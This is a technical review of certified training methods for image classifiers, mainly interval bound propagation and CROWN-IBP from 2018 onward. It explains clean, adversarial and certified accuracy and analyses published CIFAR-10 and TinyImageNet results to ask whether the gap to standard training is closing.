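# Certified accuracy from certified training, 2018 to 2026: is the gap to standard training closing?

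## What certified accuracy is and how the gap is measured

Certified training methods train neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a program can afterwards prove that small changes to an input will not change the network's answer. A network trained this way makes more mistakes on ordinary, unaltered images than a network of the same design trained for accuracy alone. Since 2018, researchers have published many methods meant to narrow this gap in accuracy. Whether they have succeeded depends a good deal on which gap one measures.

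### Adversarial examples and the perturbation radius

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) cites a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues for the term. Proving anything about such inputs requires a definition of "slightly", and nearly all work on certified training uses the ℓ∞ threat model. Under this model, an attacker may change every pixel value in the image, each by at most the perturbation radius ε, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

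Digital images store each value as one of 256 brightness steps, so researchers write ε as a fraction of 255. If a pixel has a red value of 128, the attacker may move it to anything between 127 and 129 at ε = 1/255, between 126 and 130 at 2/255, and between 120 and 136 at 8/255, which is about 3% of the full range in either direction. Even at 2/255, counting only whole steps, each value can take five settings. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, so the attacker can choose among 5 to the power of 3,072 images, a number with more than 2,100 digits. That is too many to test one at a time, so a guarantee has to come from reasoning about the network itself.

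### Three accuracies for one network

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the network's classification stays correct under every change within ε. A verifier is a program that computes limits on the network's outputs.

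Suppose a network correctly classifies 80 images in a hypothetical test set of 100. An attack finds changes that make the network misclassify 12 of those 80, leaving 68. A verifier then proves that the network is robust on 63 of the 68. Both the attack and the proof failed on the other five, so a better attack might still succeed on them. The network therefore has a clean accuracy of 80%, an adversarial accuracy of 68% and a certified accuracy of 63%, and its true robust accuracy is between 63% and 68%.

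The order of the three numbers in the example holds generally. A proof covers every image within ε, including the unaltered one, so the network must classify a certified image correctly. The proof also covers every change the attacker is allowed to make, so no attack on that image can succeed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, is never below certified accuracy.

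A network's certified accuracy cannot exceed its adversarial accuracy when both are measured on the same images, but published tables sometimes mix image sets. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) lists a network with an adversarial accuracy of 32.30% and a certified accuracy of 32.6%. The certified figure can exceed the adversarial one because it covers only the first 500 test images.

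### Two bounds on the worst case

Training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less weight to the correct label. For robustness the relevant loss is the worst one that an attacker could cause. Kaulen and colleagues credit Madry and colleagues (2018) with writing this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

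Here x is a training image with label y, x′ is any altered version within ε, f_θ is the network and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on one image. The outer minimization finds parameters that make this loss as low as possible on average over the data. The inner maximum is the difficult part, because computing it exactly is as hard as verifying the network. Verification is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network.

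Training therefore uses a stand-in, and there are two natural ones. An attack supplies the first. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Whatever altered image x_adv it ends on, the true maximum is at least as high as the loss there, so the attack gives a lower bound. A relaxation supplies the second. It replaces the network with a simpler object whose outputs include everything that the network could produce within ε, and perhaps more. The worst case over this larger set can only be as bad or worse, so the relaxation gives an upper bound:

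$$L\big(f(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\;\le\;L\big(-\underline{z}(x,y),\,y\big)$$

The symbol z̲ stands for the relaxation's lower bounds on the margins. A margin is the network's score for the correct label minus its score for a wrong one. If every margin stays above zero throughout the permitted range, the image is robust.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier has two classes, one margin m and the common loss ln(1 + e^(−m)). The smallest margin anywhere within ε of an image is 0.5, so the image is robust and the true worst-case loss is 0.47. An attack that stops a little early finds a margin of 0.9 and reports a loss of 0.34, which is too low. A loose relaxation can guarantee only that the margin stays above −1.2, which gives a loss of 1.46. This is too high, and because the guaranteed margin is negative, the relaxation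 cannot prove that the image is robust.

Adversarial training minimises the lower bound on the worst-case loss. This bound can fall while the true worst-case loss stays high, if the network only becomes harder to fool with the attack used in training. Certified training in its original form minimises the upper bound, usually computed by interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network layer by layer. A low upper bound guarantees a low worst-case loss, but to reach one the network must also become simple enough for a crude relaxation to give tight bounds.

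### Verifiers, branch and bound, and the clock

After training, a verifier decides which test images count toward certified accuracy. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) defines a verifier as sound if every property it proves holds, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. Certified accuracy requires a sound verifier but not a complete one, and completeness takes a lot of computation. An incomplete verifier computes one relaxation and stops, so it can return no verdict on a robust image, as in the example with the margin of −1.2. A complete verifier continues until it has an answer, if it has enough time.

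Complete verifiers mostly use branch and bound, a general search method that *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) applied to networks. The method exploits the structure of the ReLU, the non-linear unit in these networks, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU is stable, and behaves as a linear function, if its input has the same sign for every permitted image. Otherwise it is unstable, and the relaxation has to approximate it.

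A toy network has one input x between −1 and 1 and a margin of 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Each ReLU can output anything from 0 to 1, so a verifier that bounds them separately gets a lower bound of 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, which is too low to prove that the margin is positive. The verifier can prove it by splitting the problem by the sign of x. For x ≥ 0, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.2. By symmetry, the same bound holds for x < 0, so the margin is positive for every input.

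Real verifiers do the same on a larger scale. In the procedure that *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into the case where its input is negative and the case where it is not, and bounds each. If a case has a positive lower bound, it is finished; otherwise the verifier splits it again. The search stops if it finds a counterexample, meaning an actual image with a negative margin. Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, each remaining case is linear and easy to settle, so the method is complete.

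The number of cases can reach 2^N for N ReLUs (*Learning to Split*, 2025), so 40 unstable units could mean about a trillion. Good bounds finish most branches early, but not always, so every evaluation sets a time limit per image. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) allowed 1,000 seconds in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that re-ran the main methods in one code base. They tried two fast incomplete verifiers first, then used MN-BaB, the complete verifier of Ferrari and colleagues, on the images left over. De Palma allowed 600 seconds, down from 1,800 in his earlier work.

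An image counts as not certified if the verifier runs out of time, even though the image may be robust, because certified accuracy counts only images proved robust. Any other rule would reward slow verifiers, since one that never finished would leave every image undecided. The annual competition for verifiers also gives no points for a timeout. It gives 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and deducts 150 for a wrong result (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

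A certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as the network. The size of this effect depends on how the network was trained. In CTBench, a CIFAR-10 network trained on interval bounds alone had a certified accuracy of 54.22% at 2/255 when the verifier also used only interval bounds, and 55.99% with MN-BaB. For a network trained with MTL-IBP, which combines the loss on an attack with a loss from interval bounds, the same two verifiers gave 0.62% and 64.41%. The choice among good complete verifiers seems to matter much less. When Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another complete verifier, their results differed on 15 of 10,000 images.

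Verification is also slow enough to affect how research is done. The MTL-IBP network took 10 hours to train and about 75 hours to certify, and De Palma's longest verification runs took roughly 12 days.

### The benchmarks, and what happens without certified training

Most results concern three datasets and four settings. De Palma gives the sizes.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Training images | Evaluation images | Usual ε |
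|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1/255 |
| ImageNet64 | 64 × 64 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 1/255 |

The usual network is CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers and more than 10 million parameters. In CTBench, CNN7 with standard training, which aims only for clean accuracy, correctly classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 test images and 47.96% of TinyImageNet's. This literature uses CNN7's standard accuracy as a reference point, but the network is tiny by current standards, and higher accuracy is possible on both datasets.

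Adversarial training makes CNN7 fairly robust to attacks, but the verifier may still be unable to prove that robustness. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks at 2/255 and got a clean accuracy of 88.67% and an adversarial accuracy of 72.41%. They then ran the verifier on the first ten test images for up to 1,000 seconds each. It could not prove any of them robust, and they put the certified accuracy at approximately zero.

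Ten images is a small sample, and a network with a true certified accuracy of 26% would still score zero about one time in twenty. But De Palma ran the check on 500 images per benchmark, using his own adversarially trained CNN7 networks, and found certified accuracies of 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.0% on ImageNet64. The figure for TinyImageNet was 17.4%, so "near zero" is accurate for CIFAR-10 but not in general. De Palma trained the TinyImageNet network with a heavier penalty on large weights than the others, which may partly explain its higher score.

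Close to three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images withstood every attack tried at 2/255, and many of them may be robust, so these results don't show that the networks are fragile. Ferrari and colleagues explain that the verifier cannot finish because a network trained without verification in mind has many unstable ReLUs, splitting each one settles little, and the bounds are loose to begin with. Certified training aims to produce networks that the verifier can finish checking. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable units by sampling and found it consistently lower after certified training than after adversarial training, by a factor of three in one comparison on handwritten digits.

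The main other ways to obtain a certificate are randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-constrained networks. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a probabilistic guarantee. Lipschitz-constrained networks are designed to limit how fast the output can change with the input. De Palma notes that both work best under a different threat model, ℓ2, which limits the overall size of the change to the image rather than the change to each value.

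### Three gaps

"The gap" between certified and standard training can mean at least three things. The clean-accuracy gap is the accuracy of a standard network minus the clean accuracy of a certified-trained one. It measures how much accuracy a user loses on ordinary images. The full gap is the accuracy of a standard network minus the certified accuracy of a certified-trained one, which is the share of images that network provably classifies correctly under attack. The empirical-certified gap is the best adversarial accuracy of any network minus the best certified accuracy of any network, both measured at the same ε. It does not include the accuracy of a standard network.

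The gaps below are differences between CTBench's figures, in percentage points. In each row, the certified-trained network is the one trained with MTL-IBP, because it had the highest certified accuracy on all three benchmarks. The last column compares only CTBench networks, so a stronger adversarially trained network from elsewhere would make that gap larger.

| Benchmark | Clean-accuracy gap | Full gap | Empirical-certified gap |
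|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 12.45 | 26.86 | 8.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.99 | 55.86 | 7.07 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 11.99 | 20.23 | 5.43 |

Increasing the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 triples the first gap, doubles the second and slightly shrinks the third. The same experiments can therefore support both the claim that the larger radius is much harder and the claim that certified accuracy is about equally close to accuracy under attack at both radii.

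The gaps can also move in opposite directions over time. The original publication of MTL-IBP reported 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and CTBench's version of the same method has 78.82% and 64.41%. The full gap therefore narrowed by 1.17 points while the clean-accuracy gap widened by 1.29. Whether that is progress depends on which gap is used, and partly on how the researchers tuned the method, because most of these methods have a parameter that trades clean accuracy against certified accuracy. At the setting that relies entirely on attacks, the method becomes plain adversarial training, which has a clean-accuracy gap of only 2.60 points but almost no certified accuracy.

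The empirical-certified gap can also narrow without any new training, because a stronger attack lowers the adversarial accuracy of existing networks and a stronger verifier raises their certified accuracy.

The full gap between standard and certified accuracy includes the empirical-certified gap. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the full gap is 26.86 points. The best adversarial accuracy in CTBench is 72.42%, which is 18.85 points below the standard network's accuracy and 8.01 points above the certified accuracy. At 8/255, the corresponding differences are 48.79 and 7.07 points, so nearly nine tenths of the full gap would remain even if a verifier could prove robustness for every image that withstood the attacks.

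## Interval bound propagation, 2018

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is one of the crudest ways to bound a network's outputs. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) found that a network can adapt to these crude bounds during training, although early results had suggested that certified training needed more precise ones. At the larger of the two usual CIFAR-10 radii, training with IBP gave higher certified accuracy than any earlier method in the paper's comparison.

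### Tighter bounds and their cost

The main rival method came from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017). The adversarial polytope is the set of all outputs a network can produce for the permitted versions of one image. Its shape is complicated, so the method uses a relaxation that encloses it in a larger convex shape.

The enclosure comes from relaxing the unstable ReLUs. If a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 3, the relaxation allows any output in the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the straight line joining its two ends. At an input of 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.75. Once every unstable ReLU is relaxed this way, finding the worst margin is a linear program. Solving one for each training image at each step would take far too long, but any feasible solution of the dual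 program gives a valid bound, and Wong and Kolter compute a good one with a backward pass through the network.

The amount of computation still grows with the square of the number of hidden units, because the exact calculation needs a separate pass for every input value and every unstable ReLU. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, made this growth linear. They estimated the sums that took the most computation from 50 random projections during training and computed the exact bound only at test time, so the final certificates did not rest on an estimate. Training was still slow, with one pass through CIFAR-10 taking 48 seconds for a network with 6,244 hidden units and 28 minutes for a residual network with 107,496.

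Wong and colleagues got their best single-network results on CIFAR-10 with the residual network. At 2/255 it had a clean accuracy of 68.28% and a certified accuracy of 53.89%, compared with about 20% for the best earlier certified result. At 8/255 these fell to 28.67% and 21.78%. More capacity did not reliably help at that radius. A convolutional network with ten times as many hidden units as the smallest one had a lower certified accuracy, 16.57% against 20.75%. Wong and colleagues explain that the robust loss acts as a penalty on the weights, strong enough to set many filters to zero, so much of a large network goes unused.

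They also reported 63.59% certified accuracy at 2/255 for a cascade, a series of networks in which each one handles only the images that its predecessors could not certify. That is close to the 64.41% that MTL-IBP reached in CTBench years later, but the cascade's certificate is weaker than a single network's. Suppose network A fails to certify an image and network B then certifies it with the correct label. The proof covers only network B, so an attacker could move the image to a nearby one that network A certifies with a wrong label, and the cascade would return that label. Nothing in the procedure they describe rules this out, so only the single-network figures belong in a comparison of certified accuracies.

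DiffAI, which Mirman and colleagues published in 2018, propagates either a box or a zonotope through the network layer by layer. Using a box is equivalent to IBP, while a zonotope also records how different units depend on the same inputs. A full zonotope takes much more computation because, for a CIFAR-10 image, each unit needs at least 3,072 coefficients, one for each input value, while a box needs only two numbers per unit. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison, DiffAI's best CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 had a clean accuracy of 54.2% and a certified accuracy of about 35%. Those figures cover 500 test images, and the radius is approximate because Mirman and colleagues measured it after rescaling the pixel values.

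### How the intervals pass through a network

At the input, IBP's two limits are the pixel value minus ε and the pixel value plus ε. Most of the work happens in affine layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights W and add a vector b; convolutions are a special case. For these layers it is convenient to replace the two limits with a centre μ, halfway between them, and a radius r, half the distance between them. Layer k then computes

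$$\mu_k = W\mu_{k-1} + b, \qquad r_k = |W|\, r_{k-1}$$

and the new limits are μ_k − r_k and μ_k + r_k. Here |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The signs drop out because an attacker who wants to push a unit as high as possible raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Either way, an input with weight w and radius r adds |w| times r to the unit's radius.

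The ReLU is simpler. Its output never falls when its input rises, so IBP applies it directly to the two limits, and the interval from −1 to 3 becomes 0 to 3. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

At the end, each class has a score, called a logit, with its own lower and upper limit. IBP assembles the worst combination, taking the lower limit for the correct class y and the upper limit for every other class:

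$$\hat z_i(\varepsilon) = \begin{cases} \underline z_i & \text{if } i = y \\ \overline z_i & \text{if } i \neq y \end{cases}$$

There need not be any image that produces these scores. But if the correct class still has the highest score in this combination, no permitted image can change the answer. The training loss mixes the ordinary loss on the unaltered image with the same loss on the worst-case logits:

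$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\varepsilon), y)$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. When ε is zero, the two terms are equal, so the method is standard training.

Gowal and colleagues tighten the bounds at the last layer by merging the subtraction of class scores into that layer before bounding the scores. Suppose the correct class has the score h + 1 and a wrong class has the score h, where h is a hidden unit between 0 and 2. Bounding the scores separately gives a margin of at least 1 − 2 = −1, while subtracting them first gives the exact margin, h + 1 − h = 1. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this lowered the median verified error (100% minus certified accuracy) of a small network from 25.67% to 24.94% and barely changed that of a large one. Replacing the softplus loss used in earlier work with cross-entropy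 had a larger effect, lowering the small network's error from 26.21% to 24.94%.

### Where the intervals lose information

The merging trick only works for the last layer. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$$

Neither ReLU receives a negative input, so y = (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1 for every permitted x. IBP starts with centre 0 and radius 1. The inputs to the hidden units have centres 2 and 1, each with radius 1, so they lie in [1, 3] and [0, 2], and the ReLUs leave these intervals unchanged. The output weights, 1 and −1, give a centre of 2 − 1 = 1 and a radius of 1 + 1 = 2. IBP therefore bounds y within [−1, 3] and cannot prove that y is positive.

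For y to reach −1, the first unit would have to be 1, which requires x = −1, and the second would have to be 2, which requires x = 1. IBP allows this combination because it tracks the range of each unit separately, without recording that both depend on the same x. A linear bound that keeps x as a symbol until the end gives exactly 1. Each layer of a real network loses information in this way, so intervals prove almost nothing about a network that was not trained for them.

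Training can repair this by changing the weights. Suppose both hidden units multiply x by a factor a between 0 and 1:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(ax+2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(ax+1)$$

The output is still 1 for every x, so the clean loss does not depend on a. But the hidden units now lie in [2 − a, 2 + a] and [1 − a, 1 + a], and IBP bounds y within [1 − 2a, 1 + 2a]. With the loss ln(1 + e^(−y)), the worst-case loss is 1.31 at a = 1, 0.60 at a = 0.4 and 0.31 at a = 0, where it equals the clean loss. Gradient descent on the worst-case loss therefore shrinks a. Once a is below one half, the proof succeeds, although the network still computes the same function.

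Gowal and colleagues show the same thing happening in a small network with three hidden layers, trained on 13 points in a plane. The interval box around the possible outputs is far too large at the start but fits them much more closely after 800 steps. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove that IBP training of a wide enough network with one hidden layer very probably reaches zero robust training error, so that the interval bound certifies every training image. But the theorem requires a very small radius ε, which shrinks with the cube of the number of training images and with the number of input values to the power 2.5. For CIFAR-10 these two factors multiply to more than 10^22, so the theorem seems unlikely to cover a radius like 2/255. Above the permitted radius, the proof gives no guarantee, however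 wide the network is.

The adjustment did no harm in the toy example because the output did not need x. A real classifier needs its pixels, though, and with a smaller weight on a pixel, it uses less of that pixel's information. Gowal and colleagues found that most entries in their networks' first-layer filters were close to zero. They take this as a sign that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can do, and conclude that larger networks are often preferable. This limit probably explains a good part of the loss in clean accuracy.

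### Raising ε from zero

Larger networks are harder to bound tightly because the interval radius can grow at every layer. A 3 by 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights. Before training, their average absolute value might plausibly be 0.05. If every input has the same radius, the filter multiplies it by 28.8, and a ReLU then halves the radius of an interval centred near zero. Five such layers multiply the radius by more than 600,000. A starting radius of 8/255 becomes about 19,000, while the actual values in the network are around 1.

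A loss computed from such bounds carries almost no information about the images. The quickest way to reduce it is to shrink all the weights until the network gives every image the same answer. This seems to have happened when Gowal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST without their schedule for ε. None exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is exactly what a network scores by always answering "one", since 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones. They used ε = 0.4, a very large radius chosen to strain the method, and this failure may be less likely at a smaller radius.

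The schedule starts with standard training and gradually makes the task harder. On CIFAR-10, training lasts 100,000 steps. For the first 5,000, ε is 0 and κ is 1. Over the next 50,000, ε rises linearly to its final value while κ falls linearly to either 0.5 or 0, whichever gave the better result. At step 30,000, halfway through the ramp, ε is half its final value and, if κ is falling to 0.5, the worst-case loss has a weight of one quarter. The last 45,000 steps use the final values. At each stage the weights only have to adapt to intervals slightly wider than those they already handle, which keeps the bounds from exploding.

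Gowal and colleagues call the schedule for ε necessary, while changing κ slowly gives networks a better balance between clean and certified accuracy. Wong and colleagues had already increased ε over the first 20 epochs (passes through the training images) of their own runs. Gowal's team also trained for a radius 10% larger than the one they tested, so a network meant for 8/255 was trained at 8.8/255.

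### Results on CIFAR-10

The conference version, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues), gives the same CIFAR-10 results as the 2018 preprint. The attack is PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts. The verifier is a complete one, a mixed-integer program with a limit of 10 minutes per image and a linear relaxation as a fallback. The table shows percentages of the 10,000 test images. Wong and colleagues used their own relaxation as the verifier for their published figures and ran no attacks.

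| ε | Training | Clean error | Error under attack | Verified error | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Wong and colleagues, as published | 31.72 | – | 46.11 | 53.89 |
| 2/255 | Same method, re-run by Gowal and colleagues | 36.01 | 45.11 | 49.96 | 50.04 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 29.84 | 45.09 | 49.98 | 50.02 |
| 8/255 | Wong and colleagues, as published | 71.33 | – | 78.22 | 21.78 |
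| 8/255 | Same method, re-run by Gowal and colleagues | 71.03 | 78.14 | 79.21 | 20.79 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 50.51 | 65.23 | 67.96 | 32.04 |

At 8/255, IBP's certified accuracy is ten points higher than that of the published network of Wong and colleagues, and its clean accuracy is about 21 points higher. Its lead over the best earlier result is smaller. Dvijotham and colleagues had trained a second network to produce the bounds and reached a verified error of 73.33%, with almost the same clean error as IBP. That verified error is five points higher than IBP's, but it was measured at a slightly smaller radius, 7.65/255, so IBP's advantage at the same radius is somewhat larger.

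At 2/255, IBP does worse than the older method's published residual network. The two methods appear to tie in the table only when IBP is compared with the re-run, which did nearly four points worse than that network. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that this is the one setting where IBP does worse, and suggest that the relaxation of Wong and colleagues gives better feedback when the radius is small.

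The undecided images, which survived the attack but have not been proved robust, make up 4.9% of the test set for IBP at 2/255 and 2.7% at 8/255. Some of them may well be vulnerable. Gowal and colleagues found an MNIST image of an eight that the network still classified correctly under a PGD attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts, but the complete verifier then found a permitted change that made the network read it as a two.

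At a radius of 8/255, training had made the crude IBP bound nearly as good as a complete search. Verification with IBP alone gave a verified error of 68.44%, only half a point above the complete verifier's figure. At 2/255, IBP alone gave 55.88%, which was 5.9 points above the complete verifier's.

Gowal and colleagues also claim that IBP has a lower error under attack at 8/255 than adversarial training (65.23% against 75.95%). This holds only for the networks they trained, and their large adversarially trained network was probably overfitting. Under a weaker, 20-step attack, the best published adversarial training result was an error of 52.96%, compared with 60.1% for IBP.

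### What the speed paid for

Much of IBP's success came from being cheap. On a small MNIST network, one epoch took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with adversarial training and about two minutes with the method of Wong and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues spent the savings on size. Their large network has 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters, and they could not get the older method to run on it. (They also trained a network on ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with a verified error of 93.87% at 1/255.)

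Comparing networks of the same design separates the effect of network size from the effect of the bounds. Gowal's team took their small and medium designs from Wong and colleagues, so this section compares the verified errors published by Wong's team with those of IBP.

| ε | Network | Wong and colleagues | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Small | 52.75 | 56.43 |
| 2/255 | Medium | 46.59 | 54.78 |
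| 2/255 | Large | – | 49.98 |
| 8/255 | Small | 79.25 | 72.93 |
| 8/255 | Medium | 83.43 | 72.33 |
| 8/255 | Large | – | 67.96 |

At 2/255, the tighter relaxation does better than IBP on networks of equal size, by eight points on the medium network, and IBP needs the large network to come close. A complete verifier would if anything widen that lead, since it could only lower the error figures of Wong and colleagues. At 8/255, IBP does better at either size. Its speed does not explain why the cruder bound gave better training on the same network, so the common summary that IBP won because it scales is right for the smaller radius at most.

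### The cost of reproducing the result

The verified error of 67.96% depends on a very long training run. Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs, or 160 million images counting repeats, in batches of 1,600 on 32 tensor processing units, Google's machine learning chips. With 350 epochs and batches of 50, the verified error rose to 71.70%. This 3.7-point increase removes more than a third of IBP's lead over the published result of Wong and colleagues and leaves IBP less than two points ahead of Dvijotham and colleagues. A laboratory with the released code but without the hardware should expect an error closer to 71.70%.

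Verified error also varies by chance between training runs, at least in small networks. Over ten MNIST runs at ε = 0.4, the middle half of the verified errors spanned 23.10% to 26.63% for the small network and 16.00% to 16.74% for the large one. Gowal and colleagues report a single figure for each CIFAR-10 network.

The 2018 IBP result at 2/255, however, understates what intervals can do. CTBench reports 55.99% for IBP alone, six points higher, with a different network and a training recipe refined over years. That is also above the 53.89% that Wong and colleagues had published for their residual network.

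The size of the gap in 2018 therefore depends on which standard network is used as the reference. Gowal's team trained one with a clean accuracy of 83.34%, which puts the full gap at 33.32 points for 2/255 and 51.30 for 8/255. Measured against CTBench's standard network, which has a clean accuracy of 91.27%, the gaps for the same 2018 certified networks are 41.25 and 59.23 points. The gap of 55.86 points that CTBench gives for MTL-IBP at 8/255 is larger than 51.30 only because CTBench's reference network is more accurate; certified accuracy has risen since 2018.

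## CROWN-IBP, 2019, and why tighter bounds did not win

At the end of 2018, intervals gave better results at 8/255, while a tight linear relaxation did better at 2/255. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) combined the two bounds in CROWN-IBP, which did better than their own IBP runs at both radii. At 8/255, however, they used the tighter bound only early in training and finished on plain intervals, because linear relaxations had done badly at that radius. Researchers have since puzzled over why a looser bound would be better to train on.

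### A linear bound on the output

CROWN, a verification method from 2018, keeps every bound as a linear function of the input until the last step. To do this it replaces each unstable ReLU with two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For an input between −1 and 3, it is 0.75(z + 1), which is also the upper side of the triangle in Wong and Kolter's relaxation. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN uses a slope of 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise, to minimize the area between the lines.

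The calculation then runs backwards from the output. A margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs. To bound it from below, CROWN replaces a ReLU with its lower line if its weight in the sum is positive, and with its upper line if the weight is negative. The result is linear in the inputs of those ReLUs. These inputs are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so the same substitution works again, layer by layer, down to the pixels. At the end the margin is at least a·x + b for some coefficients a and b, and the smallest value of this expression over all permitted versions of an image x₀ is

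$$a\cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon\sum_k |a_k|$$

For x between −1 and 1, intervals bound the network y = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) only to [−1, 3], but this method finds its exact output. Both units are always active on that range, so the substitution gives (x + 2) − (x + 1). The x cancels before the method applies the range of x, which proves that y = 1.

Linear bounds can also help with unstable units. The margin 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which earlier needed a split by the sign of x, has two unstable ReLUs. Because both have negative weights, we replace them with their upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, to bound the margin from below. These lines always add up to 1, so the margin is at least 0.2, which is the exact minimum, without a split.

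### Intervals for the hidden layers

CROWN needs l and u for every hidden ReLU to draw its lines. The full method finds them by running a backward pass from each hidden unit as if it were an output. In a network with L layers of n units each, this takes about Ln times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass, which is far too much for training.

CROWN-IBP instead gets the hidden limits from interval bounds, which take little compute, and runs the backward pass only from the output. The computation then grows with the number of classes, which is ten on CIFAR-10. The interval limits are wider, so the lines fit less closely than in full CROWN, but the final bound still accounts for how different units depend on the same pixels.

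The training loss mixes the two lower bounds on the margins:

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z,y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(-[(1-\beta)\,\underline m_{\mathrm{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline m_{\mathrm{CROWN\text{-}IBP}}],\,y\big)$$

As in Gowal and colleagues' loss, κ weights the loss on unaltered images. The new parameter β shifts training from the linear bound (β = 1) to the interval bound (β = 0). If the interval bound on the margin is −1.2 and the linear bound is 0.4, then β = 0.5 gives a bound of −0.4. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the robust part of the loss remains an upper bound on the worst-case loss throughout training.

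In most experiments, Zhang and colleagues lowered β from 1 to 0 while ε rose to its final value. They reasoned that interval bounds are very loose only at the start, before the weights have adapted. Their measurements fit this, as the linear bound was much tighter than the interval bound when ε began to rise, and the difference had almost disappeared by the end. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they kept β at 1 throughout. They did not tune β, so their results do not show that these schedules were the best.

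### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracies in percent. All networks except that of Wong and colleagues use Gowal's large design.

| ε | Training | Clean | Certified | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Wong and colleagues | 68.28 | 53.89 | Their own relaxation |
| 2/255 | IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 70.16 | 50.02 | Complete |
| 2/255 | IBP, re-run by Zhang and colleagues | 60.78 | 44.81 | Intervals |
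| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 | 53.97 | CROWN-IBP bound |
| 8/255 | IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 49.49 | 32.04 | Complete |
| 8/255 | IBP, re-run by Zhang and colleagues | 41.57 | 29.19 | Intervals |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 45.98 | 33.06 | Intervals |

Zhang and colleagues present the result at 2/255 as a reduction in verified error from 55.88% to 46.03%. The 55.88% is for Gowal's network checked with intervals alone, and a complete verifier had already removed about six of those ten points. A complete verifier might also have raised CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP ties with the residual network of Wong and colleagues on certified accuracy, but its clean accuracy is three points higher.

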